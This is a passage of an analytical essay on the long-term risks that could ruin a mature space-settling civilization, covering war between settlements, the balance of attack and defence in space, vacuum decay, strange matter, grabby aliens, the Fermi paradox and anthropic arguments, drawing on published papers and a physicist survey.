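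The expansion of the universe can eventually separate distant regions for good. Keys quoted an estimate from the AI model o3 that this would take about 20 billion years, and Donders thought it seemed accurate. Donders conceded that until then, the survivors of a disaster at the centre would be a thin shell of settlers moving outwards, with the destruction close behind. If space were not expanding, a frontier moving at 99% of the speed of light with a lead of a million years would stay ahead for only 100 million years, and it would need a lead of about 200 million years to stay ahead for 20 billion.

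A civilization that spread far enough would eventually consist of regions that can no longer affect each other. Donders estimates that the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will be isolated from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. From then on, each region would face only dangers that start within it, and losing every region would be very unlikely. But the expected share of value lost would still equal the average risk per region. If each of a thousand isolated regions had an independent 30% chance of ruin, at least one would almost certainly survive, but the civilization could still expect to lose 30% of its remaining value.

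### Insecurity between settlements

A war between settlements could spread destruction without any exotic physics. Émile Torres argued in an article in *Futures*, and in a popular version for *Nautilus*, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, that people who settled distant worlds would diverge in biology, culture and values, and would be too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Each settlement would then have reason to fear the others, like people in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, who live without a ruler and cannot trust one another.

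The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) inspired the *Futures* article, also thinks that expanding into space raises existential risk. As Stone recalls his argument, even a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be a point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and people on Earth could no longer control the colony.

The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He agrees that any strategy for the cosmic future should consider the danger of vast suffering, but calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He sees a real danger that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. According to Nautilus, he calculated that settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, would allow about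 10⁴⁶ people to come into existence every century. Torres asks whether those lives would be worth living.

Whether fear leads to war depends largely on how likely a surprise attack is to succeed. Suppose a settlement cares only about its own survival, and a first strike either removes the threat for good or fails and brings fatal retaliation. The settlement does better to attack if it thinks its neighbour is more likely to destroy it than a first strike is to fail. That threshold is 1% if first strikes succeed 99% of the time, and 50% if they succeed half the time. Settlements that can survive an attack and strike back therefore have much less to fear from each other.

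The writer Gwern expects deterrence to fail in space and thinks pre-emptive strikes are nearly guaranteed. He contrasts nuclear weapons with older forms of war, in which fortifications could hold out and an enemy's mobilization was visible for weeks or months. Stone argued similarly in 2025 that destruction is easier than construction, since nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, though countries take centuries to build. He could not imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to defeat them.

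### Attack and defence between galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, reached the opposite conclusion by analyzing a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Millidge assumes that each galaxy holds a single civilization that has all useful technology and can use its whole galaxy's energy, and that nothing travels faster than light.

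The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. Millidge calculates that an entire galaxy could focus about 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. Tearing Earth apart would take about 10³² joules (its gravitational binding energy), so the beam would destroy the planet in about a millisecond. (Millidge writes ten microseconds, but that doesn't match his figures.) The victims would have no warning, because no signal can arrive before the light.

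However, an attacker in Andromeda sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can still predict the positions of stars and planets well enough to hit them, but not the position of a habitat with engines. If the habitat changes its velocity by one metre per second in an unpredictable direction, then after five million years its distance from its expected position could be up to about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Covering that area would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ shots, or about nine million years at a thousand shots per second, the top of Millidge's range.

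Missiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light could correct their course on the way. The light from their launch would reach the defender more than 250,000 years before they did, although an attacker could try to hide them by keeping them cold and dark. A defender only has to blind a missile or push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. Invasion fleets would be harder to hide because they have to slow down before they arrive. Their engines would point at the defender and be visible for thousands of years.

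Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would need far fewer resources than its attacker. Conquest would use more resources than the captured galaxy would provide, so only attackers with another motive, such as ideological hatred, would try it. The defender would have to live in scattered habitats on shifting orbits, with hidden spare industry, so that attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Even in peacetime, a scattered civilization uses energy less efficiently, and its largest minds think more slowly because signals take longer to travel between their parts.

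Rob Wiblin, who presented the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, stresses that it applies only to a mature, dispersed and mobile civilization. A newly mature one would still be on a single planet, whose orbit an attacker could predict far in advance. He thinks humanity could almost certainly place backups on random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years, so this vulnerable period could be short.

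### War between neighbours

Torres is mainly concerned with settlements that are much closer together, where Millidge finds only a small advantage for defence. If the target is four light years away, the attacker's information is eight years old when the beam arrives. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second could then be anywhere within about 250,000 kilometres of its expected position. The attacker could cover that area in about 700,000 shots, which would take twelve minutes at a thousand shots per second. A change of a hundred metres per second would raise the time to nearly three months. Nearby settlements can therefore protect themselves by moving, but they have to change speed by much more than distant ones, and they get much less warning of missiles.

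Millidge leaves out spying, cyberattacks and the spread of harmful ideas, although he expects defenders to win in cyber warfare between equally advanced AI civilizations. A settlement that trades and communicates with its neighbours may be more vulnerable to these threats than to bombardment.

Finnveden also puts the chance that attack has the advantage in space below 50%, because, much as Millidge argues, a target that moves unpredictably is hard to hit from far away. By 2026, Stone had also come to think that basic physics favours defence. This weakens three of the largest items on his list but does not help against vacuum decay. An attacker who wants territory has no use for a weapon that destroys everything, including the attacker. Someone who wants to end all life, perhaps to stop widespread suffering, might use it, and Stone considers this the most likely motive for a galaxy-wide disaster.

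An advantage for defence would help keep a bad settlement from conquering good ones, but it would also protect the bad settlement from others with good reason to attack it. Aviel Parrack, commenting on Stone's post, imagined a settlement that tortures its inhabitants forever. If defence is strong enough, the rest of the civilization could send ships to rescue the victims and still fail, unless it had agreed on some means of intervention before the settlers left.

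## Vacuum decay and other physical catastrophes set off by technology

If defence has the advantage in space, vacuum decay is most of what remains of Stone's case for near-certain ruin. The danger depends on whether empty space is already in its most stable state and, if it isn't, whether anyone could push it into a more stable one.

### How a vacuum decays

Physicists describe the world in terms of quantum fields that fill all of space. Particles are small disturbances in these fields, and the vacuum is the state with no particles. Most fields are zero in the vacuum, but the Higgs field, which gives electrons, quarks and other particles their mass, is above zero everywhere. It keeps that value because changing it takes energy, just as pushing a boulder out of a valley does.

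There may be a deeper valley beyond the next hill, at a much higher value of the field. If so, our vacuum is metastable, meaning it survives small disturbances but is not the state of lowest energy. A quantum field can cross the hill without enough energy to climb it, a process called tunnelling. This would happen first in one tiny region, forming a bubble of the lower-energy vacuum.

*Destroying the universe*, an online essay about whether anyone could cause this deliberately, compares the process to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. The surface of a bubble costs energy and its interior releases energy. In the simplest approximation, a bubble of radius *R* has a total energy of

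4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε,

where σ is the cost per unit of surface and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. Below a radius of 2σ/ε, the bubble can lower its energy by shrinking, so it disappears. Above that radius it lowers its energy by growing, and nothing stops it.

The released energy would accelerate the bubble's wall to almost the speed of light. Inside the bubble, fundamental particles would become so heavy that atoms would collapse, as Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) explains. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably then collapse under gravity, which leaves little hope that new life could arise there.

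Backups do not help, because the bubble destroys every settlement it reaches, and the light that would reveal it arrives only just before the wall does. In the essay's model, each newly settled galaxy might trigger decay after some delay. If the delay is a million years, even settlers at the frontier can stay ahead of the bubble only by expanding at more than about 99.99% of the speed of light.

### Whether our vacuum is metastable

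The Standard Model, the accepted theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, implies that the vacuum is probably metastable. Whether it is depends mainly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, and on the strength of the force that binds quarks together. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, found that the top quark's measured mass would have to be wrong by between 0.7 and 5.1 standard deviations for the vacuum to be fully stable. The range is wide because physicists determine the mass in several ways, with very different margins of error. The question was still open two years later. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), some determinations lie within about one standard deviation of the boundary between stability and metastability, while another lies about 2.6 above it.

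All this assumes that the Standard Model still holds at energies around a million times higher than any collider has reached. Unknown particles could make the vacuum stable. *Destroying the universe* gives the theory an 80% chance of holding well enough, and so puts the chance of a metastable Higgs field at about 70%. It also gives an 80% chance that the vacuum is metastable for reasons connected with quantum gravity, since string theory, for example, predicts a vast number of possible vacua. Overall, it puts the chance of a metastable vacuum at around 90%.

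A metastable vacuum could last almost forever if left alone. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, calculated a rate of 10⁻⁸⁷¹ decays per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light years across. The uncertainty covers hundreds of orders of magnitude, but the rate would still be only about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ if the three main measurements were all off by one standard deviation toward faster decay. Spontaneous decay of the Higgs field therefore adds practically nothing to *q*. Nobody can calculate the rate for instabilities that come from quantum gravity.

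### What nature has already tested

Physicists usually answer the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the world by pointing to cosmic rays, which are mostly protons and light nuclei. These have been colliding with each other throughout the universe's history, and the most energetic collisions probably reached about 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts, several million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator so far. If such collisions could easily trigger vacuum decay, it should have happened long ago.

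One problem with this argument is that our survival so far would look the same to us whether vacuum decay was rare or we had been extremely lucky, since nobody could observe a universe in which the vacuum had already decayed around them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to get around this using the date of Earth's formation. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, few regions would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Combining this with estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once every 1.1 billion years on average.

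They then applied the limit to accelerators. A safety report had suggested that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, which gives a risk of at most 10⁻¹² per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the date of Earth's formation is informative only about catastrophes that would also have stopped planets from forming, which asteroid impacts would not have done. Vacuum decay meets this condition, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which thanks Kent, uses the argument mainly for that case. Kent also pointed out that, on the safety report's most cautious assumptions, the relevant collisions were only ten times as frequent in nature as in accelerators, instead of a thousand times. He also denied that a risk of 10⁻¹² per year is reassuringly small when all future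 generations are at stake.

For a civilization that might last billions of years, the limit on the rate of natural catastrophes offers little reassurance. A rate of one per 1.1 billion years would give a 60% chance of destruction within a billion years. The calculated rate of vacuum decay is much more reassuring, if the theory behind it is right.

Neither argument covers what a mature civilization might do on purpose. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology. Natural collisions at enormous energies have involved two particles, and perhaps in a few cases three, so they do not show whether a machine could safely bring a thousand particles together in a carefully chosen pattern.

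### What it would take to trigger decay

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that the smallest bubble able to grow needs about 500 joules, roughly the energy of a one-kilogram weight dropped from fifty metres. But that energy must take the form of about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons in a region billions of times narrower than a proton.

A collision between two particles almost never produces such an orderly state. Strumia puts the chance at very roughly *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the number of natural collisions near the necessary energy at no more than *e*¹⁶⁰. The expected number of decays from all these collisions is therefore about 10⁻³⁶⁵. Heating a region doesn't make decay much more likely either, because a hot plasma raises the energy barrier. An accident of either kind is therefore extremely unlikely to set off Higgs decay.

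A deliberate attempt could instead use a spherical wave of about a thousand Higgs bosons, which triggers decay in Strumia's simulations if it converges on a point. Making the wave would be extraordinarily hard. One idea is to create the bosons by colliding muons, heavier relatives of electrons, at about 10⁹ GeV, but a Higgs boson of that energy travels less than half a thousandth of a millimetre before it decays. Most muon encounters produce no Higgs boson, so a thousand colliders would be far too few. *Destroying the universe* adds that bosons from ordinary collisions would not combine into a smooth wave. To produce one, the muons would have to start in an equally delicate state, spread over the whole sphere.

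In a 2026 update to his paper, Strumia considers another scheme, in which several beams of electrons with the same spin orientation meet at a point. Their combined field would create Higgs particles and trap them, and the trapped particles would stimulate the creation of more, as in a laser. In his simulation, a strong enough stream triggers decay, while one 10% weaker does not. The total energy is about that of five litres of petrol, but each electron needs several million times the energy of a proton in the LHC. Strumia says he chose favourable conditions and only a full calculation could show whether the scheme works.

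Very small black holes might also trigger vacuum decay. In 2015, three physicists in England calculated that they could seed bubbles, much as grains of salt do in water about to boil, according to Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe*. Recent work mostly contradicts this. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds only a weak effect, and *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026) concludes that black holes are most likely not enough to cause decay, including decay of the Higgs field.

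Making such a black hole might require collisions at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes important for single particles. With present methods, the accelerator would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. But Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that an advanced civilization might manage electron collisions at this energy within its home planetary system.

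*Destroying the universe* concludes that triggering vacuum decay is probably impossible even for a civilization with the resources of a galaxy. It gives a 10% chance that someone could build the required Higgs state and a 6% chance that the black-hole route would work, if the Higgs field is metastable. With a 70% chance of metastability, the two routes together come to about 10%. It then adds 16% for triggering decay through quantum gravity, which it describes as a guess, for a total of about 25%. The estimate for the Higgs state considers muon collisions but not Strumia's electron beams, so it might be somewhat low.

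### The 2025 expert survey

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked physicists for their own estimates. They identified 105 researchers who had published on vacuum decay or related subjects, or had other relevant expertise, and 20 (19%) replied. Of these, 85% had published on vacuum decay and half were professors.

Respondents were first asked how likely it is that our vacuum is only metastable. They were then asked to assume that it is, and to estimate the chance that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay, on purpose or by accident.

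| Question | Low answers | Middle answers | High answers | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the vacuum metastable? | 7 people at 0–10% | 6 at 50% | 7 at 70–95% | 45.6% |
| If so, could technology trigger decay? | 11 at 0% | 1 at 10%, 1 at 50% | 5 at 90–100% | 18.8% |

The averages hide how much respondents disagreed. Almost nobody put the chance of triggering decay near the 19% average, which also conflicts with the reported answers. Five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10% add up to at least 510 percentage points, so the average of twenty answers must be at least 25.5%.

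Most respondents agreed on what the Standard Model predicts about metastability, but only some trusted the prediction. Others expected new physics to overturn it, and several answered 50% because they thought nobody could know.

Twenty people are too few to show what physicists in general believe. Even in a random sample of that size, five high answers would be compatible with anything from about 9% to 49% of the field holding that view. This sample was not random, and Chinese scientists could not open the online form. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared alarming stories about current accelerators, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same worry led some respondents to lower their estimates. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about the results, reports a higher average for triggering, 36.3%, among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgment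 highly.

### Whether anything that physics permits can be done

All five respondents who gave high answers to the second question offered much the same reason, that if the laws of physics allow vacuum decay, a sufficiently advanced and motivated civilization could cause it. Four of the eleven who answered 0% said that if anyone could trigger decay, natural processes would already have done so.

The fact that nature has not set off vacuum decay is weak evidence that technology could not, because the most plausible methods need arrangements of particles that do not occur naturally. The hot early universe was not a test of these methods either, since heat makes it harder to push the Higgs field out of its current state.

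But the appeal to unlimited technology also goes too far. Nobody could build Finnveden's black hole, because it is heavier than all the matter in the observable universe. Triggering vacuum decay might require more control over particles than anyone could achieve. The laws of motion allow a broken egg to reassemble itself if every atom reverses its path, yet nobody could set all the atoms moving in the right way. A converging wave of a thousand Higgs bosons might be similarly out of reach. Strumia thinks basic physics provides a considerable safety margin, because quantum mechanics limits how tightly anyone can pack and aim particles. Few people have attempted the detailed calculations needed to tell whether that margin is large enough.

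### Strange matter

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would contain these and a third kind, in about equal numbers. Some physicists have proposed that strange matter is the most stable form of nuclear matter. If so, a lump of it, called a strangelet, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact.

Physicists do not know whether strange matter can be stable. According to *Abnormal dense and dilute nuclear systems* (2025), it is stable in some models, metastable in others and unstable in the rest. Small lumps, called strangelets, are the least likely to last. In calculations from *Sub-stellar Strange Quark Matter Objects* (2026), a strangelet with the mass of about a hundred protons has around 1,070 megaelectronvolts of energy per particle, compared with about 930 for iron, so it would tend to fall apart. Searches have found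 no definitive evidence of strangelets.

A stable strangelet would not necessarily spread. The strangelets modelled in calculations have a positive charge, so they would repel nuclei, which are also positive. A negative strangelet would attract nuclei and might start a chain reaction. Neutrons have no charge, so they would not repel a strangelet. *The properties of strange quark matter and evolution of strange quark stars* (2026) states that, if strange matter is the most stable form of matter, even traces of it could turn neutron stars into strange stars.

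Distance would protect against a strange-matter reaction much better than against vacuum decay. Strange matter needs ordinary matter to convert, so it could not spread through empty space by itself, although a violent conversion might throw out fragments. Other settlements could see that a planet had been lost and try to deflect anything coming from it. The survival of the other planets in the solar system is also evidence against the risk, and it avoids the selection problem because we would still be here to notice if one of them had turned into strange matter. An accident might still ruin a mature civilization on one planet, but a dispersed one would have much less to fear unless someone used strangelets as a weapon.

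### What this implies for the ruination probability

Vacuum decay contributes to *q* only if triggering it is feasible and someone does it. *Destroying the universe* estimates a 25% chance that it is feasible, which would cap the contribution at 25%. Multiplying the survey's reported averages suggests a chance of about 9%, or about 12% if the second average is really 25.5%. These figures are rough, because respondents who think metastability likely may also have unusual views about triggering.

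If the danger is real, surviving it for long would be very hard. A 90% chance of avoiding decay for ten billion years would require the combined risk from all settlements to average no more than about one in a billion per century. The known methods require deliberate effort, so much of the danger would come from people who want to cause decay or threaten to. Some people might also try to use decay as an energy source. Strumia speculates about containing a bubble with intense beams and extracting its energy, but a civilization that tried this could be ruined if it lost control.

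The risk would then depend heavily on how hard it is to trigger decay. If it took an accelerator the size of a galaxy, few groups could build one, and others would have a long time to notice the attempt. Ruin might also come late, after the civilization had realized much of its potential. If the resources of a single planetary system were enough, ruin could come early and from almost anywhere.

If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, this part of *q* is zero. If we start with a 25% chance that triggering it is feasible, proof that it is impossible would raise the expected value of good maturity by at most a third.

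## Extraterrestrials and simulators

The protections Bostrom expects a mature civilization to have work much better against dangers it creates itself than against outside adversaries, which he thought might be the main source of ruin. A civilization can understand all of its own technology without knowing what outsiders intend. Foresight helps less against an opponent who can anticipate the response, and a government that keeps peace among its own settlements has no authority over outsiders. Having many colonies still helps because an enemy must defeat them all, but the attacks would not be independent.

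### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how far away alien civilizations might be. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. They assume all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed, and that no civilization like ours appears in space a grabby one already controls.

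One of the model's three inputs is the number of "hard steps" in the evolution of advanced life, meaning steps that take far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number from the timing of events in Earth's history. After adjusting this estimate to apply to whole galaxies, they use a power of 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

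Another input is how often grabby civilizations arise. The estimate comes from treating today as a typical date for one to begin, since humanity might soon start one. The last input is how fast they expand. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see some of them as huge regions in the sky. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so most observers who still have their own planet see none of them. We see none, which suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

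The grabby civilizations model is meant to explain why humanity is so early. About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, and the hard-steps formula makes advanced life much more likely on planets where it has longer to evolve. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future. But if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, all other civilizations have to appear before then.

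On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the model's galaxy density, neighbours would start out roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. If they expand at half the speed of light and the power is 6, our descendants would have a 50% chance of first meeting a grabby civilization between 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now, and a 1% chance of meeting one within 19 million years. Humanity would presumably have reached maturity long before then, so this danger counts almost entirely towards *q*.

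### How firm the estimate is

The hard-steps formula is disputed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes an alternative in which the evolution of beings like humans was more predictable, though it does not claim to refute the older model. If there were few or no hard steps, humanity would not be surprisingly early, so there would be less reason to posit grabby aliens.

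Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the conclusion also depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from a group of actual observers. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this assumption, with civilizations that have not become grabby as the group. The replication uses the same group but gives a 64% to 92% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, depending on the starting estimates. It favours grabby neighbours only if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

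Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were random draws from all *possible* observers, which favours hypotheses on which there are many observers like us. The probability that we are alone then falls below 0.1%. Kipping (2026) gets a similar result in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* without assuming any hard steps. If civilizations and expansion waves become more common together, the waves also leave less room for new civilizations, so the number of observers like us is highest when about 63% of the universe is already full.

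So anyone estimating *q* has to choose between two assumptions that philosophers dispute, one of which makes neighbours nearly certain and the other fairly unlikely. Suppose that a meeting has a 10% chance of leading to total war and that humanity would lose half of such wars. Meetings would then add 5 percentage points to *q* if neighbours were certain, but only 0.75 if their probability were 15%.

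### What a meeting would cost

Grabby civilizations that meet might fight or keep a peaceful border, and Hanson and colleagues leave open which is more likely. A peaceful border would keep humanity out of all the space beyond it, but this need not count as ruin. If the neighbours were already on their way when humanity reached maturity, that space was never available, and the right correction is to use a smaller *V*. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one scenario in which a civilization from Earth ends up with about half the volume it could have filled alone. Ruin would mean losing the space it held, or being confined to a tiny part of it.

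Even total war affects expected value less than the added risk of ruin suggests. Suppose ten equal civilizations share a region that any of them could have filled alone. With peaceful borders, each gets a tenth. If they fight until one has everything, each has a 10% chance of getting the whole region. Its expected share is still a tenth, but its chance of ruin rises from zero to 90%. A real war would also destroy resources. In a toy model from Center on Long-Term Risk, the winner gets only the space it could have reached by itself, so fighting leaves everyone worse off on average.

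### Reasons to attack

The dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, holds that the universe is quiet because every civilization hides from the others and destroys any that it finds. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to two premises. The first is that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, especially across distances that make communication slow. The second is that a weak civilization might have a technological explosion and become dangerous before anyone can react.

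Naudé presents the argument as a game in which an alien civilization that has detected Earth can strike or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth zero to the civilization, while striking has a positive value because it removes a possible future enemy. The civilization therefore strikes, so Earth should have kept quiet to avoid being detected.

The result depends on the game leaving out most of the reasons not to strike. In the game, an attacker loses nothing by striking, attacks never fail, and the two sides have nothing to gain from each other. Naudé himself mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's position to others. Suppose removing Earth is worth 1 to the attacker, while a strike that fails or reveals the attacker's position is worth -20. Striking is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is below about 5%.

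The hypothesis also applies better to young civilizations than to mature ones, which have no sudden leaps in technology left to make. The older of two mature civilizations may still have far more resources. If both expand at the same speed in all directions, one that is twice as old occupies about eight times the volume. But it would be attacking scattered settlements over enormous distances, which gives defenders a large advantage according to Millidge's analysis. A surprise attack would also be difficult, because a civilization that has rebuilt thousands of galaxies would be easy to detect.

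Naudé's second reason for conflict is that resources are finite and others will take whatever a civilization leaves unclaimed. Even a peaceful species might settle its neighbourhood to keep a hostile one out. This is a good reason to settle empty space quickly, but a much weaker reason to attack space that somebody is ready to defend. An attacker might avoid the effort of conquest by broadcasting a hostile program, or instructions for a machine that is secretly a bomb, but a mature civilization could refuse to use anything it received from strangers.

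### Reasons to settle

*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) considers aliens who value the number or diversity of civilizations and would therefore want ours to survive. The same aliens might attack us if they thought we threatened other civilizations. Rapidly expanding civilizations may tend to destroy others, just as humans have destroyed many species. Humanity would be in more danger from such aliens once it began to spread, and their response might depend on how it treated weaker species as it did so.

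Civilizations that care about different things could benefit from trade, with each using some of its resources for what the other values. In a toy model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, 37% of the space held by others offers trades in which a civilization gains more than it gives up, and 14% offers trades in which it gains at least twice what it gives up. These figures depend on an arbitrarily chosen parameter, but they show that, if such trades are possible, a civilization with neighbours could achieve more than the volume of its own territory suggests.

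### What others would do with the same space

Extraterrestrials also affect the value of saving humanity because, if humanity died out, they would settle much of the space it would otherwise have filled. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates, under the self-indication assumption, that others will already have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time our descendants get there. Others would eventually settle about 70% of the remaining 5% if humanity did not, so only about 1.5% of the reachable universe would stay empty without us. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that others would take over 84% of humanity's share, rather than 70%.

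How much this reduces the gain depends on what the others would do with the space. Let *a* be the share of humanity's space that they would take over, and *e* the value they would get from it, as a fraction of what humanity would have got. The value of a future without humanity, *W*, is then *aeV*. If a mature humanity ruined itself and disappeared, the same neighbours would take over the same space, so *u* would also be about *ae*. The gain from raising *p* by *d* becomes

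*d*(*M* − *W*) = *d*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ae*)*V*.

The table gives this gain as a share of *dV*, with *a* at 84%.

| Value of the others' use (*e*) | No later ruin | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As good as humanity's | 16% | 8% |
| Half as good | 58% | 29% |
| Worthless | 100% | 50% |
| Half as bad as humanity's is good | 142% | 71% |

Here a large *W* can no longer cause extra sensitivity to *q*, because the neighbours make up for a late loss as well as an early one. The formula does not hold if the ruined civilization keeps others out, as a permanent tyranny might, or if vacuum decay destroys the neighbours too.

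The lowest gain in the table is still about a twelfth of *dV*. A twelvefold reduction matters little to an estimate of 10⁵² lives, but it matters more to someone choosing between making survival more likely and making the future better. If aliens would use the space nearly as well as humanity would, improving how humanity uses it becomes more important relative to ensuring survival. But there is little evidence about what aliens value.

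Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the values we would hold after long reflection are probably closer to our descendants' values than to those of aliens. This makes human survival look better to pessimists. Suppose someone rates a future with humanity at −1 and one with aliens in its place at −2, and thinks aliens have a 60% chance of taking over if humanity dies out. Human extinction then has an expected value of −1.2, so this pessimist should prefer that humanity survive. Optimists should lower their estimate of the gain from human survival if they expect aliens to do some good, and raise it if they expect aliens to do harm.

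### The silent sky

Astronomers have found no sign of any civilization but ours. It would take very few expanding civilizations to fill the universe. Kipping calculates that if civilizations spread at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would have been enough. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Aaronson points out that explanations based on what aliens typically do are therefore inadequate. If there were a million alien civilizations, we would notice even a single exception that spread widely and remade everything.

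At least one step between dead matter and a widely expanding civilization must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter. If the improbable steps are early, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed them. If they are late, most civilizations at our stage fail, and ours probably will too.

A late filter would most likely act before a civilization expands. Suppose a typical civilization spread at half the speed of light for 100 million years and then collapsed. It would have occupied about a thousand galaxies, and its structures might outlast it. Suppose also that astronomers had a 90% chance of noticing the remains of at least one such civilization. Seeing no remains would then be ten times as likely if civilizations never expand as if they expand and then collapse. With a 20% chance of noticing, it would be only 1.25 times as likely.

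The true chance is hard to judge. One survey cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk looked for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. Ruins might be too faint for such a survey to detect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing such conspicuous signs, and recommends looking for weak signals and for artifacts in places such as the Moon. We also would not see vacuum decay until just before it reached us.

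We can therefore learn little from the silence about most of the period that *q* covers. But a civilization can reach maturity while it still holds a single planet, and we could not see its destruction at that point from here. If most civilizations destroyed themselves soon after maturity, the sky would look as it does now. Evidence for a late filter should lower *p*, raise the early part of *q*, or both.

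### Whether the filter is late

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg's summary of a paper he wrote with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, concludes that the absence of any sign of aliens mainly supports an early filter, meaning an improbable step before life reaches our stage. Nobody knows within many orders of magnitude how easily life begins, so even before we looked, it was quite likely that we would have no neighbours. Finding no aliens should change our most uncertain estimates the most, and those are the estimates for the early steps.

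The self-indication assumption leads to a more worrying answer because it favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, and the silence then implies that few of them go on to expand. Center on Long-Term Risk's report divides the probability of each possible success rate by that rate. If someone initially thinks 1%, 10% and 100% are equally likely, the average success rate falls from 37% to 2.7%. The report excludes rates below 1% from the start, so its model cannot reach the most pessimistic conclusions. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* adds that the same kind of reasoning favours universes in which life travels between stars. Life would then be common in our galaxy even if it rarely begins, which removes one of the best candidates for an early filter.

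Hanson and colleagues reach a related result by comparing grabby civilizations with quiet ones. If quiet civilizations last a million years, there would have to be more than ten million of them for every grabby one before we could expect even one other civilization to be active in our galaxy now. Detecting alien neighbours would therefore be a bad sign for our own prospects of expanding.

People who reject the self-indication assumption still have to answer *Universal Doomsday*, which argues that our early birth is evidence that few civilizations last. If the fraction of civilizations that succeed is equally likely beforehand to have any value, and successful civilizations contain *R* times as many individuals as the others, our chance of long-term survival is about 1/ln *R*. With *R* at a million, the argument lowers our chance from 50% to about 7%. If there are two independent threats,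 each with its own unknown survival rate, it lowers our chance from 25% to about 1%. The older doomsday argument, which considers only our own civilization, would lower the 50% to one in a million.

The self-indication assumption cancels this argument completely, but the paper's three authors disagree about whether to accept it. Anyone who accepts it faces the argument from the silent sky instead. Both arguments concern dangers that strike before a civilization spreads widely. A civilization that has already settled many galaxies has survived those dangers, so neither argument gives it much reason to expect ruin.

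### Simulators

The simulation hypothesis is that our world is a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilization. The main argument for it is that such civilizations might simulate so many people like us that nearly everyone with experiences like ours would be simulated.

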